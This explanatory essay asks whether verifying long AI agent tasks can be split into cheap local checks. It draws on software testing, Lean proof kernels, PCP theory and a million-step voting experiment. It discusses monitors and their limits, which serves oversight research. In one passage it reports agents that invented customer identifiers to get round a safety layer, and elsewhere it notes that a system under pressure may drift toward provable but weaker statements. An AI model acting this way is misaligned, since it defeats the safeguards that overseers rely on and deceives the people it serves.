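# Can the checking of long AI tasks be broken into small local checks?

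## What it means to check a long task step by step, and how the cost can grow

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop and acts through tools, such as a code editor or a web browser. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the tasks agents can finish on their own have grown longer at a roughly exponential rate. When an agent runs unattended for hours, nobody can approve every action in advance, but somebody still has to find out whether the finished work is right. A common proposal is to split the work into small steps and check each one separately. If that works, a task ten times as long takes about ten times as much effort to check. If some errors lie in how the steps fit together, or in requirements that only the finished whole can meet, the effort may grow much faster.

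The growth rate matters for AI safety because once checking takes more effort than the task itself, people come under pressure to skip it. If they do, they rely on unchecked output from systems whose aims may differ from ours. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) already notes that monitoring overhead may conflict with the demand for speed.

### A web shop in twenty steps

Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to build a small web shop for candles, and the agent divides the job into twenty steps. Step 3 sets up the product database, step 7 writes the shopping basket, step 8 adds sales tax, step 12 connects the shop to a payment company, and so on until step 20 puts the site online. Here, a *step* is one piece of a longer task that somebody can hand over and check separately.

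A *local check* covers only one step, with its inputs and outputs. To check the basket, a test program puts in two candles at 5 euros each and checks that the total is 10 euros. The test needs an *oracle*, a trusted source of right answers, which here is ordinary arithmetic. No such oracle exists for whether the product descriptions are good. Barr, Harman and colleagues explain in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that a person has to judge wherever there is no automated oracle, and that this limits automatic testing.

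Even with an oracle, a test covers only the cases somebody tries. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying every pair of numbers, at tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none.

The steps also depend on one another. An *interface* is what one part may rely on from another, such as names, data formats, the order of events, and unwritten rules. Suppose the basket passes on a total of 10, meaning euros, but the payment step reads that number as cents. Both steps pass their local checks, yet the customer is charged ten cents for ten euros' worth of candles. This is an *integration error*, a failure that appears only when parts that passed their own checks are combined. A *contract* can prevent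 it. This is a written interface that states what a part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Here, the payment step assumes it receives a whole number of cents and guarantees to charge exactly that amount, once. A checker can then compare the basket with the contract without reading the payment code.

In step 14, the agent adds discount codes and also changes how the basket stores prices. The sales tax from step 8, which had been correct, is now wrong. This is called a *regression*, which means that a later step breaks something that worked before. The local check from step 8 would catch the error if someone ran it again.

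Finally, the shopkeeper wants every page to load within two seconds. This is a *global property*, a requirement on the finished site rather than on any single step. If each of the twenty steps adds 0.15 seconds, no step looks slow, but the page takes three seconds. This requirement is easy to divide, since the shopkeeper could give each step a budget of 0.1 seconds and check each step against it. The requirement that no customer can ever see another customer's order is harder to divide, because a leak could involve almost any combination of steps.

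### What the checking costs

*Verification cost* means everything people spend to reach a given confidence that the work is right: computing, human time, and the writing of *specifications*, which are statements of what a piece of work must do. It has four parts:

total cost = checks on single steps + checks on interfaces + checks on the whole + writing of specifications

If each step takes a similar amount of work to check, the total work grows in proportion to the number of steps, n. Each check can be very quick. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and describes one monitor, AgentSpec, that checks each of an agent's actions against a set of rules in milliseconds, however long the plan is. But this kind of monitor cannot account for actions the agent has not yet chosen. For methods that mathematically verify a whole plan, the number of possible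 situations grows exponentially with the plan's length, and the systems in the review handled plans of 5 to 30 actions.

The work of writing specifications is easy to overlook. Someone has to write down what "sales tax" means for a customer abroad before anyone can check it, and a model that translates what the shopkeeper wants into a formal language may get it wrong. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, 96.1% of such translations were valid in form, but only 24.8% to 34.2%, depending on the setting, had the right meaning. They rate the certainty of that result as very low, and newer models may do better. But whatever the error rate, even a flawless check will pass wrong work if the specification it checks against is wrong in the same way.

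How fast the total grows depends mostly on how many checks the task needs. Growth is *linear* when the number of checks is proportional to n, *log-linear* when it is proportional to n log n, and *quadratic* when it is proportional to n².

| Checks | Formula | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each step | n | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| One for each hand-over in a chain | n − 1 | 9 | 19 | 99 |
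| Repeats for each step that increase with log n | n log₂ n | 33 | 86 | 664 |
| One for each pair of steps | n(n − 1)/2 | 45 | 190 | 4,950 |
| Every check so far, again after each new step | n(n + 1)/2 | 55 | 210 | 5,050 |
| One for each subset of the steps | 2ⁿ | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

If each of the shop's 20 steps uses only the result of the previous one, there are 19 hand-overs to check. If any step may disturb any other, there are 190 pairs. Some failures need a particular combination, such as a discount code, a foreign address and empty stock. Catching these means checking subsets of steps, and 100 steps have too many subsets for any computer to check them all.

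The time each check takes matters as much as the number of checks. A computer may run 5,050 short automatic tests in a few minutes. A person who spends ten minutes on each of 4,950 pairs needs 825 hours, or about twenty working weeks. But quick tests do not remove the problem at scale. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Nickell and colleagues, 2017) reports that even Google could not run its regression tests on each code change individually.

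### Why an unchecked chain decays

A task can always appear to need little checking if we accept that it will fail more often. Suppose each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the whole task is right only if every step is. Then a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ, the same formula that Dijkstra gave for a program of many components. At p = 0.99, a task of ten steps succeeds about 90% of the time, and a task of a hundred steps about 37% of the time.

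Comparing the costs of checking two tasks only makes sense at equal reliability, and a longer task needs better checks, as well as more of them, to be equally reliable. If the target is 90%, the ten-step task reaches it without any checking. The hundred-step task reaches it only if checks lower the error rate of each step from 1% to about 0.1%, which means finding and repairing roughly nine errors in ten.

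Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a formula for what an imperfect checker achieves. Let c be the share of errors that it catches, r the share of caught errors that somebody then repairs, f the share of correct steps that it wrongly flags, and b the share of those false alarms in which the "correction" does damage. The reliability of a step then becomes

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

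and the checker helps only if (1 − p)cr is larger than pfb. This condition is stricter than it looks. With steps that are already 99% right, a checker that flags 5% of correct steps, and whose corrections ruin three in ten of those, spoils about 1.5% of all steps. There was only 1% to repair in the first place.

Dastidar also measured these rates in a commercial AI analyst that edits spreadsheets and uses a recalculation engine as its oracle. The checker caught about a fifth of the faulty tasks, the system repaired about three quarters of those, and no false alarm caused damage. This is a company's study of its own product, and the rates are for whole tasks. A checker that did equally well on single steps would raise the hundred-step chain's chance of success only from 37% to about 43%.

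Repeating the checks is one way to close the gap. Suppose each pass removes half of the remaining errors. Reaching 90% then takes 4 passes over each step for a task of 100 steps, 7 for 1,000 steps and 10 for 10,000. The number of passes rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of checks is log-linear. A similar rule applies when several agents vote on every step. Both results assume that the passes or votes miss different errors, but the same model may miss the same errors again. When Dastidar had the model that wrote the spreadsheets also check them, instead of a small separate model, the number of rescued tasks fell from 6 to 2 out of 400. Those numbers are small, but they are consistent with a result that Chen and colleagues cite, in which three different monitors detected far more than three copies of one monitor with the same amount of compute.

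The formula pⁿ assumes that errors are independent, which Chen and colleagues call a useful null model rather than a confirmed law. In Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business over a very long period, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went wrong and rarely recovered. Errors that cluster like this could make checking less work if a checker can spot where a run starts to go wrong, or more work if one missed error spoils all the steps after it.

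### The case for linear growth

The best argument for linear growth goes back to Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* when interactions are strong within its parts and weak, though not negligible, between them. His example is a building with well-insulated walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. A few hours after a disturbance, all the cubicles in a room have about the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. Over several days the rooms even out too. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their average temperatures. Once the cubicles within each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track the whole building.

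On this view, well-designed work is divided into parts with many connections inside them and few between them. The code inside a shop's basket has many internal connections, but it passes only a total and a list of items to the rest of the shop. If each step connects to at most four others, however long the task becomes, 100 steps have at most 200 interfaces to check instead of 4,950 pairs. Checks on the whole task need only aggregates, such as the sum of the loading times.

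Simon's example of a faulty safe shows how many tries local checks can save. The safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a thief guessing the full combination needs about fifty billion billion tries on average. If a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, the thief can solve the dials one at a time and needs about 500 tries.

His story of two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, also shows why it matters when work is checked. Each builds watches of 1,000 parts, with a 1% chance of an interruption at every part. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he is interrupted, so only about 44 in a million attempts succeed. Hora builds stable units of ten parts and completes nine in ten of them, so Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Current agents are closer to Tempus. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) found that single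 agents spent at most 14% of their output on verification and mostly left it to the end.

For programs, Dijkstra went further and made linear growth a condition of success. If the effort of understanding a program grew with the square of its length, he wrote in *On Understanding Programs*, "we had better admit defeat". His example is a program of N choices in a row, each of the form "if this holds, do A, otherwise do B". Following every route through it takes N × 2ᴺ steps of reasoning, because there are 2ᴺ routes of N actions each. Someone who first works out what each choice achieves, whichever branch the program takes, needs two steps per choice and N more to combine the results, for a total of 3N. With twenty choices, the first method takes about 21 million steps and the second takes 60. In *The Humble Programmer*, he denied that any law of nature imposes quadratic growth, and said he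 had looked for a fundamental reason why abstraction must fail and found none.

Simon acknowledged that nearly decomposable systems are very rare among all conceivable systems, although common in nature, and Dijkstra proposed that programmers confine themselves to programs they can manage intellectually. The work of checking therefore grows linearly only if the designer makes that possible, and a web shop built to a tight deadline may not have a design that allows it.

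### The case for faster growth

Frederick Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, argued that large software does not behave like this. Programmers turn two similar parts into one shared part, so a larger program contains more *different* parts, unlike a larger building, which may just contain more of the same bricks. The parts usually interact in nonlinear ways, and the complexity of the whole grows "much more than linearly". Redesigning the software cannot remove all of this complexity, because much of it comes from outside interfaces that other people designed. The candle shop has to accept the payment company's format and the tax rules of every country it sells to.

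The argument gets stronger as local checks improve, because they remove errors inside steps and so leave a larger share of the remaining errors between steps or in the whole task. A team can therefore spend years improving its local checks and get less and less benefit. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that handle customer transactions. A safety layer blocked up to 94% of the individual actions that broke the rules, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the layer blocked the legitimate route, the agents made up customer identifiers to get past it, and then made up others. This is one study of two fairly small open models, and nobody has reproduced its figures, so it is evidence that such a gap can occur but not of how large the gap usually is.

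Dijkstra and Brooks differ most sharply over whether a short summary of a part can contain everything the other parts rely on. The count of 3N steps depends on each summary being correct and including everything that matters. Brooks objected that descriptions that abstract away a program's complexity often abstract away its essence. In the candle shop, "the basket returns the total" is a true summary of step 7, but it omits whether the total is in euros or cents.

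## Mathematical proofs: where checking every step is enough

In mathematics, a short summary of one part can contain everything the other parts rely on. For example, anyone who uses Pythagoras' theorem needs only its statement, not its proof. The mathematician Thomas Hales calls a proof formal when it has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). This takes so many steps that a computer usually does it. OpenAI and Anthropic used a program called Lean to check their proofs in 2026.

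### How a proof checker works

In Lean, a person or an AI writes the proof as code, often in a compressed form such as "simplify both sides". One part of Lean expands the code into a proof that spells out every inference. A separate program, the *kernel*, checks each inference against a fixed list of rules and accepts only those that fit. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that nobody needs to trust the part that expands the code, because the kernel has to reject bad inferences by itself. So it doesn't matter whether a careful mathematician wrote the proof or a model guessed it.

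A proof that 1 + 1 = 2 shows what the kernel does. Write S(x) for the number after x, so that 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules define addition. Rule A is x + 0 = x, and rule B is x + S(y) = S(x + y). The proof has three lines:

1. S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0), by rule B with x = S(0) and y = 0.
2. S(0) + 0 = S(0), by rule A with x = S(0).
3. S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)), by using line 2 to replace S(0) + 0 in line 1.

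To check line 1, the checker puts S(0) and 0 into rule B and compares the symbols. To check line 3, it looks at lines 1 and 2 and at nothing else. If line 2 said S(0) + 0 = 0, it would not match rule A, and the checker would reject it without any idea of what addition is for. (Lean would in practice do all three lines as one calculation.)

Local checks are enough for proofs because each rule produces only true lines from true lines, so if every line passes, the last one is true. Later lines cannot change earlier ones, so a line that has passed stays correct. A line can also use an earlier result only as written, so it cannot depend on an unwritten convention, such as whether an amount is in euros or cents. Since a working kernel accepts no wrong inference, a proof does not become less reliable as it gets longer.

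A checker makes one check per inference, so the work grows roughly linearly with the length of the written-out proof. The checks are fast. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that one new kernel checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, so the kernel checks about 25,000 lines per second. At that rate, a proof of 13 million lines would take about nine minutes, and a library of a billion lines, which people in the Lean community already propose, would take about eleven hours.

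These figures are optimistic, because a single line of code can hide a very long calculation, and memory may run out before time does. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The attempt ran out of memory, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura also warns that the present way of rechecking proofs with independent kernels does not scale to developments of this size. He wants incremental checking, which would avoid repeating the whole check after every change. Without it, every old check is run again after each new step, so the total amount of checking grows with the square of the number of steps.

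Someone also has to write out the proof, and until recently this was most of the work. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a swarm of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. By November, Anthropic could do it in 30 hours.

The kernel can itself have bugs, and a single bug that lets someone prove a contradiction lets them prove anything, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted the proof because the kernel skipped a check on an unusual kind of definition. An independent kernel called nanoda also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

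Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blamed a design that puts too much into the kernel, and said he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. De Moura's account, two days later, partly answers this: an AI system at OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. Lean now also comes with a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The old kernel checked that proof, so some circularity remains. But people only have to do the work of making a kernel trustworthy once for all proofs, however long they are.

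### What people still have to read

The kernel checks that a proof proves the statement in the file, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement, and the error shows up when the proof fails. A true statement that is weaker than its readers believe is more dangerous. *GCY's audit of the claimed degree-4 P = NP proof (UACD)* (2026), from the website Go Check Yourself, examines one such case. The proof's author claimed that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly (P = NP). The Lean code passed the kernel, with no gaps and no extra axioms, but its theorems do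 not imply P = NP. They guarantee an answer for every puzzle only if one limit in the method may grow with the puzzle, whereas the claim needs that limit to stay at 4.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, many with Lean proofs. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Checking the formal statements against the original problems took longer. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that nobody had yet confirmed that they matched, and in mid-November Xena still found no systematic effort to do so. For about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960,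 but its main Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that the checking works. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, so three papers picked at random would all lack it about one time in six.

A proof can be checked before anyone understands it, and the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems to be an example. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which every item gets one of k colours, and each rule links two items so that the colour of one fixes the colour of the other. It states that for every error level, however small, some number of colours k makes it NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem with quickly checkable solutions) to distinguish puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles where hardly any can. Aaronson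 (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate, although it seemed that no human had understood it yet. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper unreadable without AI help.

One of her complaints was that the paper relied on earlier work without explaining why it applied. This is a serious gap for a human reader, but Lean rules it out by requiring a proof that an earlier theorem's conditions hold before the theorem can be used. A person still has to read the statement closely. If it were written with "for *some* error level" instead of "for every", it would be a much weaker theorem that already followed from older results, and the kernel would still accept the proof.

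OpenAI's proof from 24 November that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 shows what this reading involves. The exponent describes how fast the number of arithmetic operations grows as the matrices get larger. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, read the file that contains the formal statement. The file defines a program as a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each as one operation, and requires the result to equal the matrix product exactly. It then states that the lowest achievable exponent is 9/4.

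Maier noticed that the file leaves out division, which the 111-page paper allows. The difference is small, since Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that divisions can be removed over infinite fields without changing the exponent, but only someone who compared the two texts could have found it. The proof behind that short file is far longer. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) counted 257,771 lines in 592 modules, and two kernels accepted all of them. The audit also notes that the Lean proof does not include the paper's exact bound for matrices of a given size.

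People have to read more when more of the definitions are new. People have already carefully checked Mathlib's definitions, so there is little to read when a statement uses only those. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) quotes the full statement of the theorem, which fits in four lines.

| Result | What a person has to read, beyond Mathlib | Length of the proof | Source |
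|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 4 lines | 13 million lines | Asher, Xena |
| A strip without zeros of the Riemann zeta function | 9 lines | a 199-page paper | Leech and colleagues |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | one short file | 257,771 lines | Maier, Go Check Yourself |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 lines | tens of thousands of pages in the literature | Xena, Quanta Magazine |
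| Hodge conjecture | over 10,000 lines | statement only | Xena |

The classification of finite simple groups catalogues the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement is long because it has to define very complicated objects that Mathlib mostly lacks. Xena reports that, as of November, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. According to the post, the best evidence that they are right is that an AI from the startup Axiom proved the theorem. This is reasonable evidence against random slips, because a slip would probably have made the theorem false. It is weaker evidence against errors introduced by a system under pressure to succeed, which may drift towards whichever version of the statement it can prove.

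A correct formal proof also does not show that the written proof is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that an AI can change the meaning of an argument while translating it, and that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Asher found a milder version of this in the Fermat proof, where some intermediate results are narrower than those in the papers they come from, though none of the differences he investigated revealed an error. The objection matters to readers who want to learn from the paper or build on its lemmas, but not to those who only want to know whether the theorem is true and have read the formal statement.

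### Checking a proof without reading it all

The Unique Games Conjecture belongs to a field that grew out of the *PCP theorem* (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"). A kernel reads the whole proof, but the theorem shows that a checker can check a proof while reading almost none of it. Arora, Lund, Motwani and colleagues (1998) proved the theorem in *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems*, building on work by Arora and Safra.

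For a formal statement and a limit n on the length of its proof, the theorem provides a special proof format and a checker that tosses a number of coins proportional to log n. The tosses determine which few bits the checker reads, and the number of bits is the same however large n is. If the statement has a proof within the limit, that proof always passes when rewritten in the special format. If it has none, any purported proof fails at least half the time, so its chance of passing twenty independent checks is less than one in a million. The checker may miss a slip in the proof of a true statement when the slip doesn't affect whether the statement is true.

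The format spreads every error over the whole text. If a proof consisted of just two numbers, we could treat them as the starting height and slope of a straight line, and write down the line's height at 100 points instead of the numbers themselves. Two different lines cross at most once, so changing either number changes at least 99 of the 100 heights, and checking one random point will almost certainly reveal the change. Real constructions use more complicated polynomials, and they also need to test that the written values come from a polynomial and that the proof it encodes follows the rules.

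In the original theorem, the new proof could be longer than the old one by some fixed power of n. Irit Dinur (2007), in *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification*, reduced this to n times a power of log n, which is only slightly worse than n log n. Whoever submits the proof still has to write it all out in the new format, but the checker avoids nearly all of the work. Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy had already described a use for this in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (1991), where one reliable PC could monitor many supercomputers running powerful but unreliable software. Their checker needs the statement itself in an error-correcting code, because otherwise it might miss a small change in the statement being proved.

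### Certificates that cover everything so far

A PCP is produced only once the whole proof is available, but people may want assurance during a very long computation. In *Incrementally Verifiable Computation or Proofs of Knowledge Imply Time/Space Efficiency* (2008), Paul Valiant imagined a computation that lasts for many generations. Each generation hands its results to the next, which has to decide whether to trust them and carry on, because repeating all the earlier work would take too long.

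Valiant's solution attaches a short certificate to the current state of the computation. The certificate for step 1,001 shows that this step followed the rules and that a valid certificate existed for the first 1,000 steps. That earlier certificate covers the steps before it in the same way, so the latest one covers the entire history. The certificate does not get longer, because Valiant's method merges two certificates of length k into one of length k.

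The person running the computation needs total time essentially linear in the original running time, and memory polynomial in what the original computation used. The person checking needs essentially constant time and memory, which is even better than linear growth. But the guarantee is weaker than a kernel's, because false certificates exist and the method relies on a cryptographic assumption that nobody with realistic computing power can find one.

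### When each part needs a map of the whole

Proofs and computations are sequences of steps, but many systems are networks in which every part has several neighbours. *Proof Labeling Schemes* (Korman, Kutten and Peleg, 2010) studies when the nodes of a network can check a property of the whole network if each sees only its own surroundings. Each node is given a label, which it compares with its neighbours' labels. If the property holds, there must be a set of labels that passes the check at every node. If it does not hold, every possible set of labels must fail the check at one or more nodes.

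Suppose some of the cables in a computer network are marked, and the marked cables should form a *spanning tree*, meaning that they connect all the computers without any loops. Each computer has a label that identifies a common root computer and gives the distance to it along the marked cables. Each computer checks that its neighbours' labels identify the same root. It also checks that exactly one of its marked cables leads to a computer one step closer to the root (or none, if it is the root itself) and that the rest lead to computers one step further away. If the marked cables contain a loop, these checks cannot all pass, because the computer in the loop labelled as furthest from the root would have to have two closer neighbours. At least one computer therefore detects the error, although none examines the whole loop. Each label needs a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the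 number of computers, which is about 20 bits for a network of 1,000.

Other properties are far more expensive. Göös and Suomela (2016), in *Locally Checkable Proofs in Distributed Computing*, sorted them by the number of bits per node, up to constant factors:

| Global property of a network with n nodes | Bits per node | Bits in total |
|---|---|---|
| The nodes split into two groups with no link inside either group | 1 | n |
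| No such split exists | log n | n log n |
| Three colours are not enough to give all linked nodes different colours | at least n²/log n | at least n³/log n |
| Some rearrangement of the nodes leaves all the links the same | n² | n³ |

No property of the network's shape needs more than about n² bits per node, because that is enough to give every node a complete map of the network. The last property in the table can't be checked with much less. With 1,000 nodes, the map takes about 500,000 bits, and every node needs a copy. The check can still be split among the nodes, but this saves almost nothing because each node needs information about nearly the whole network.

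The candle shop's rule that no customer may see another's order might likewise be easy or hard to divide, depending on how much information each step requires about the others. The theorems do not settle which, because they are only about the shape of networks.

### What ordinary work lacks

All of these methods start from a complete formal specification. A kernel and a PCP need an exact statement, Valiant's certificates need the exact rule that leads from one state to the next, and a labelling scheme needs an exact definition of the property. Fermat's Last Theorem fits in four lines because mathematicians have spent centuries on definitions and Lean users have spent years putting them into Mathlib. Programmers can write a comparable specification for software, as the developers of the seL4 operating system kernel did, but it is much longer. Nobody knows how to write one for arguments in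 ordinary language, such as those in a debate between AI systems. The candle shopkeeper can specify in one line that the basket's total equals the sum of its prices, but no library defines what it means for a product description to mislead a customer.

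## A million-step puzzle solved by voting on every step

When there is no specification to check a step against, one substitute is to have a language model do the step several times and keep the most common answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this on a very long puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, used a small, cheap model to make more than a million correct moves in a row.

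### One model call for each move

The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi. Twenty disks of different sizes lie on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move them all to the third peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. Meyerson and colleagues cite a test by Apple researchers in which leading models of 2025 had to write out the whole solution at once. The models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but as more disks were added they soon failed every time.

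MAKER gives each move to a separate model call. Every call receives the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks, and the same strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't move it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, which are passed to the next call.

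For each move, MAKER collects several answers and counts identical ones as votes for the same candidate. It stops once one candidate is k votes ahead of every other. With k = 3, the first three answers are enough if they are identical. If one differs, voting continues until a candidate leads by three, for instance four votes to one.

MAKER also discards some answers before counting votes: those longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and those in the wrong format, because both are signs that the model is confused. In one very long answer, the model overlooked that disk 2 was underneath disk 1, so it found three legal moves where, according to the instructions, there should be only one. It then repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones.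 The format rule also enforces a small part of the specification by rejecting any position in which disks 1 to 20 do not each appear exactly once.

### Why the cost is log-linear

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case for a vote. In any given order, four right votes and one wrong vote have probability p⁴(1 − p), while four wrong votes and one right vote have probability p(1 − p)⁴. The first result is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely as the second. The ratio is the same for five to two, or for any other score with a lead of three. For a lead of k, the odds that the right answer wins are therefore (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1. At p = 0.99 and k = 3, they are 970,299 to 1. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all s moves right is

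success = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

At p = 0.99, raising k by one multiplies the odds by 99, so the task can be about 99 times as long at the same reliability. k therefore only has to grow with the logarithm of s. Each move takes about k/(2p − 1) answers on average, so the total number of answers grows with s ln s. The table gives the numbers for a 95% chance that the whole task is right.

| Accuracy of one answer (p) | Steps (s) | Lead needed (k) | Answers per step | Answers in total |
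|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 3 | 3.1 | 3,100 |
| 0.99 | 1,000,000 | 4 | 4.1 | 4.1 million |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 5 | 6.3 | 6,300 |
| 0.9 | 1,000,000 | 8 | 10 | 10 million |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 25 | 125 | 125,000 |
| 0.6 | 1,000,000 | 42 | 210 | 210 million |

A task a thousand times as long costs about 1,300 times as much at p = 0.99 and about 1,700 times as much at p = 0.6. The answers for each move can be generated in parallel, so the running time grows only linearly with the task's length.

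The cost grows exponentially with the number of moves in one call. An answer with m moves is useful only if nearly all of them are right, because two answers with errors in different places don't match. According to the formula, putting m moves in each call multiplies the cost by about 1/pᵐ⁻¹. At p = 0.99, ten moves per call cost 9% more than single moves, a hundred cost 2.7 times as much, and a thousand cost about 23,000 times as much.

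These figures may make long calls look better than they are, because they assume that a model is as accurate in a long call as in a short one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) compared a model's results on the same 24 calculations as a complete task and as the first half of a task with 48. The model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the complete task, but in only 573 of 800 when they were the first half.

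However, in the mathematical model of *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), each hand-over between calls reduces accuracy. Single-step calls therefore beat one long run only if a model deep into a long run loses more accuracy per step than it would from a hand-over. Otherwise, chunks of several steps may still beat the long run, because each chunk needs only one hand-over. Hanoi is unusually easy to split because the list of disks on each peg contains everything the next call needs.

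### The run and the move that took 18 rounds

Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rates of several models on a random sample of moves and calculated what each would cost on the full puzzle. The cheapest commercial model for the full puzzle was gpt-4.1-mini, which does not reason at length before answering. It needed k = 3. More capable models made fewer errors, but their higher prices would have added thousands of dollars over a million steps. The full run had no errors. Most moves needed only three votes, and the number still undecided fell exponentially after that.

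Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. Disk 13 was alone on the second peg, and the third peg held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 at the top. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In the wrong answers, the model read the third peg's list backwards, took disk 14 for the top disk, and put disk 13 on it. Some of these answers listed disk 13 at one end of the stack and some at the other, so MAKER counted them as two different candidates. This split the votes for the same mistake, which made it easier for the right answer to win. A short program that checks whether a move is legal would have rejected both wrong candidates immediately.

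Meyerson and colleagues tested whether errors were independent by running the model twice on the same 10,000 sampled moves. No move was wrong in both runs, which is consistent with independence, since independent errors at a rate of about one in a thousand would produce only 0.01 double errors on average. But a sample of this size would probably miss a hard move that comes up once in 100,000 moves. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than the one or two times expected from independent errors. Discarding long and malformed answers reduced these double errors but hardly changed the average error rate.

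Voting picks the wrong move when most answers contain the same error. For a million-move task to succeed 95% of the time, this has to happen on fewer than about one in twenty million moves. A test on 10,000 moves is too short to establish that. The full run is better evidence, but a million moves without a failure only suggest a rate below about three in a million, for this puzzle and this model.

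### When most answers share a mistake

Voting can accept a wrong answer if enough votes agree on it, whereas a proof checker rejects a bad inference however many people believe it. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) classifies MAKER's votes as random redundancy rather than logical deduction. If each vote has only a 0.4 probability of being right and all wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time. Raising the lead to ten reduces this to less than 2%. When the wrong answers differ from one another, the right answer's probability can be below one half, but it must still be higher than that of any single wrong answer.

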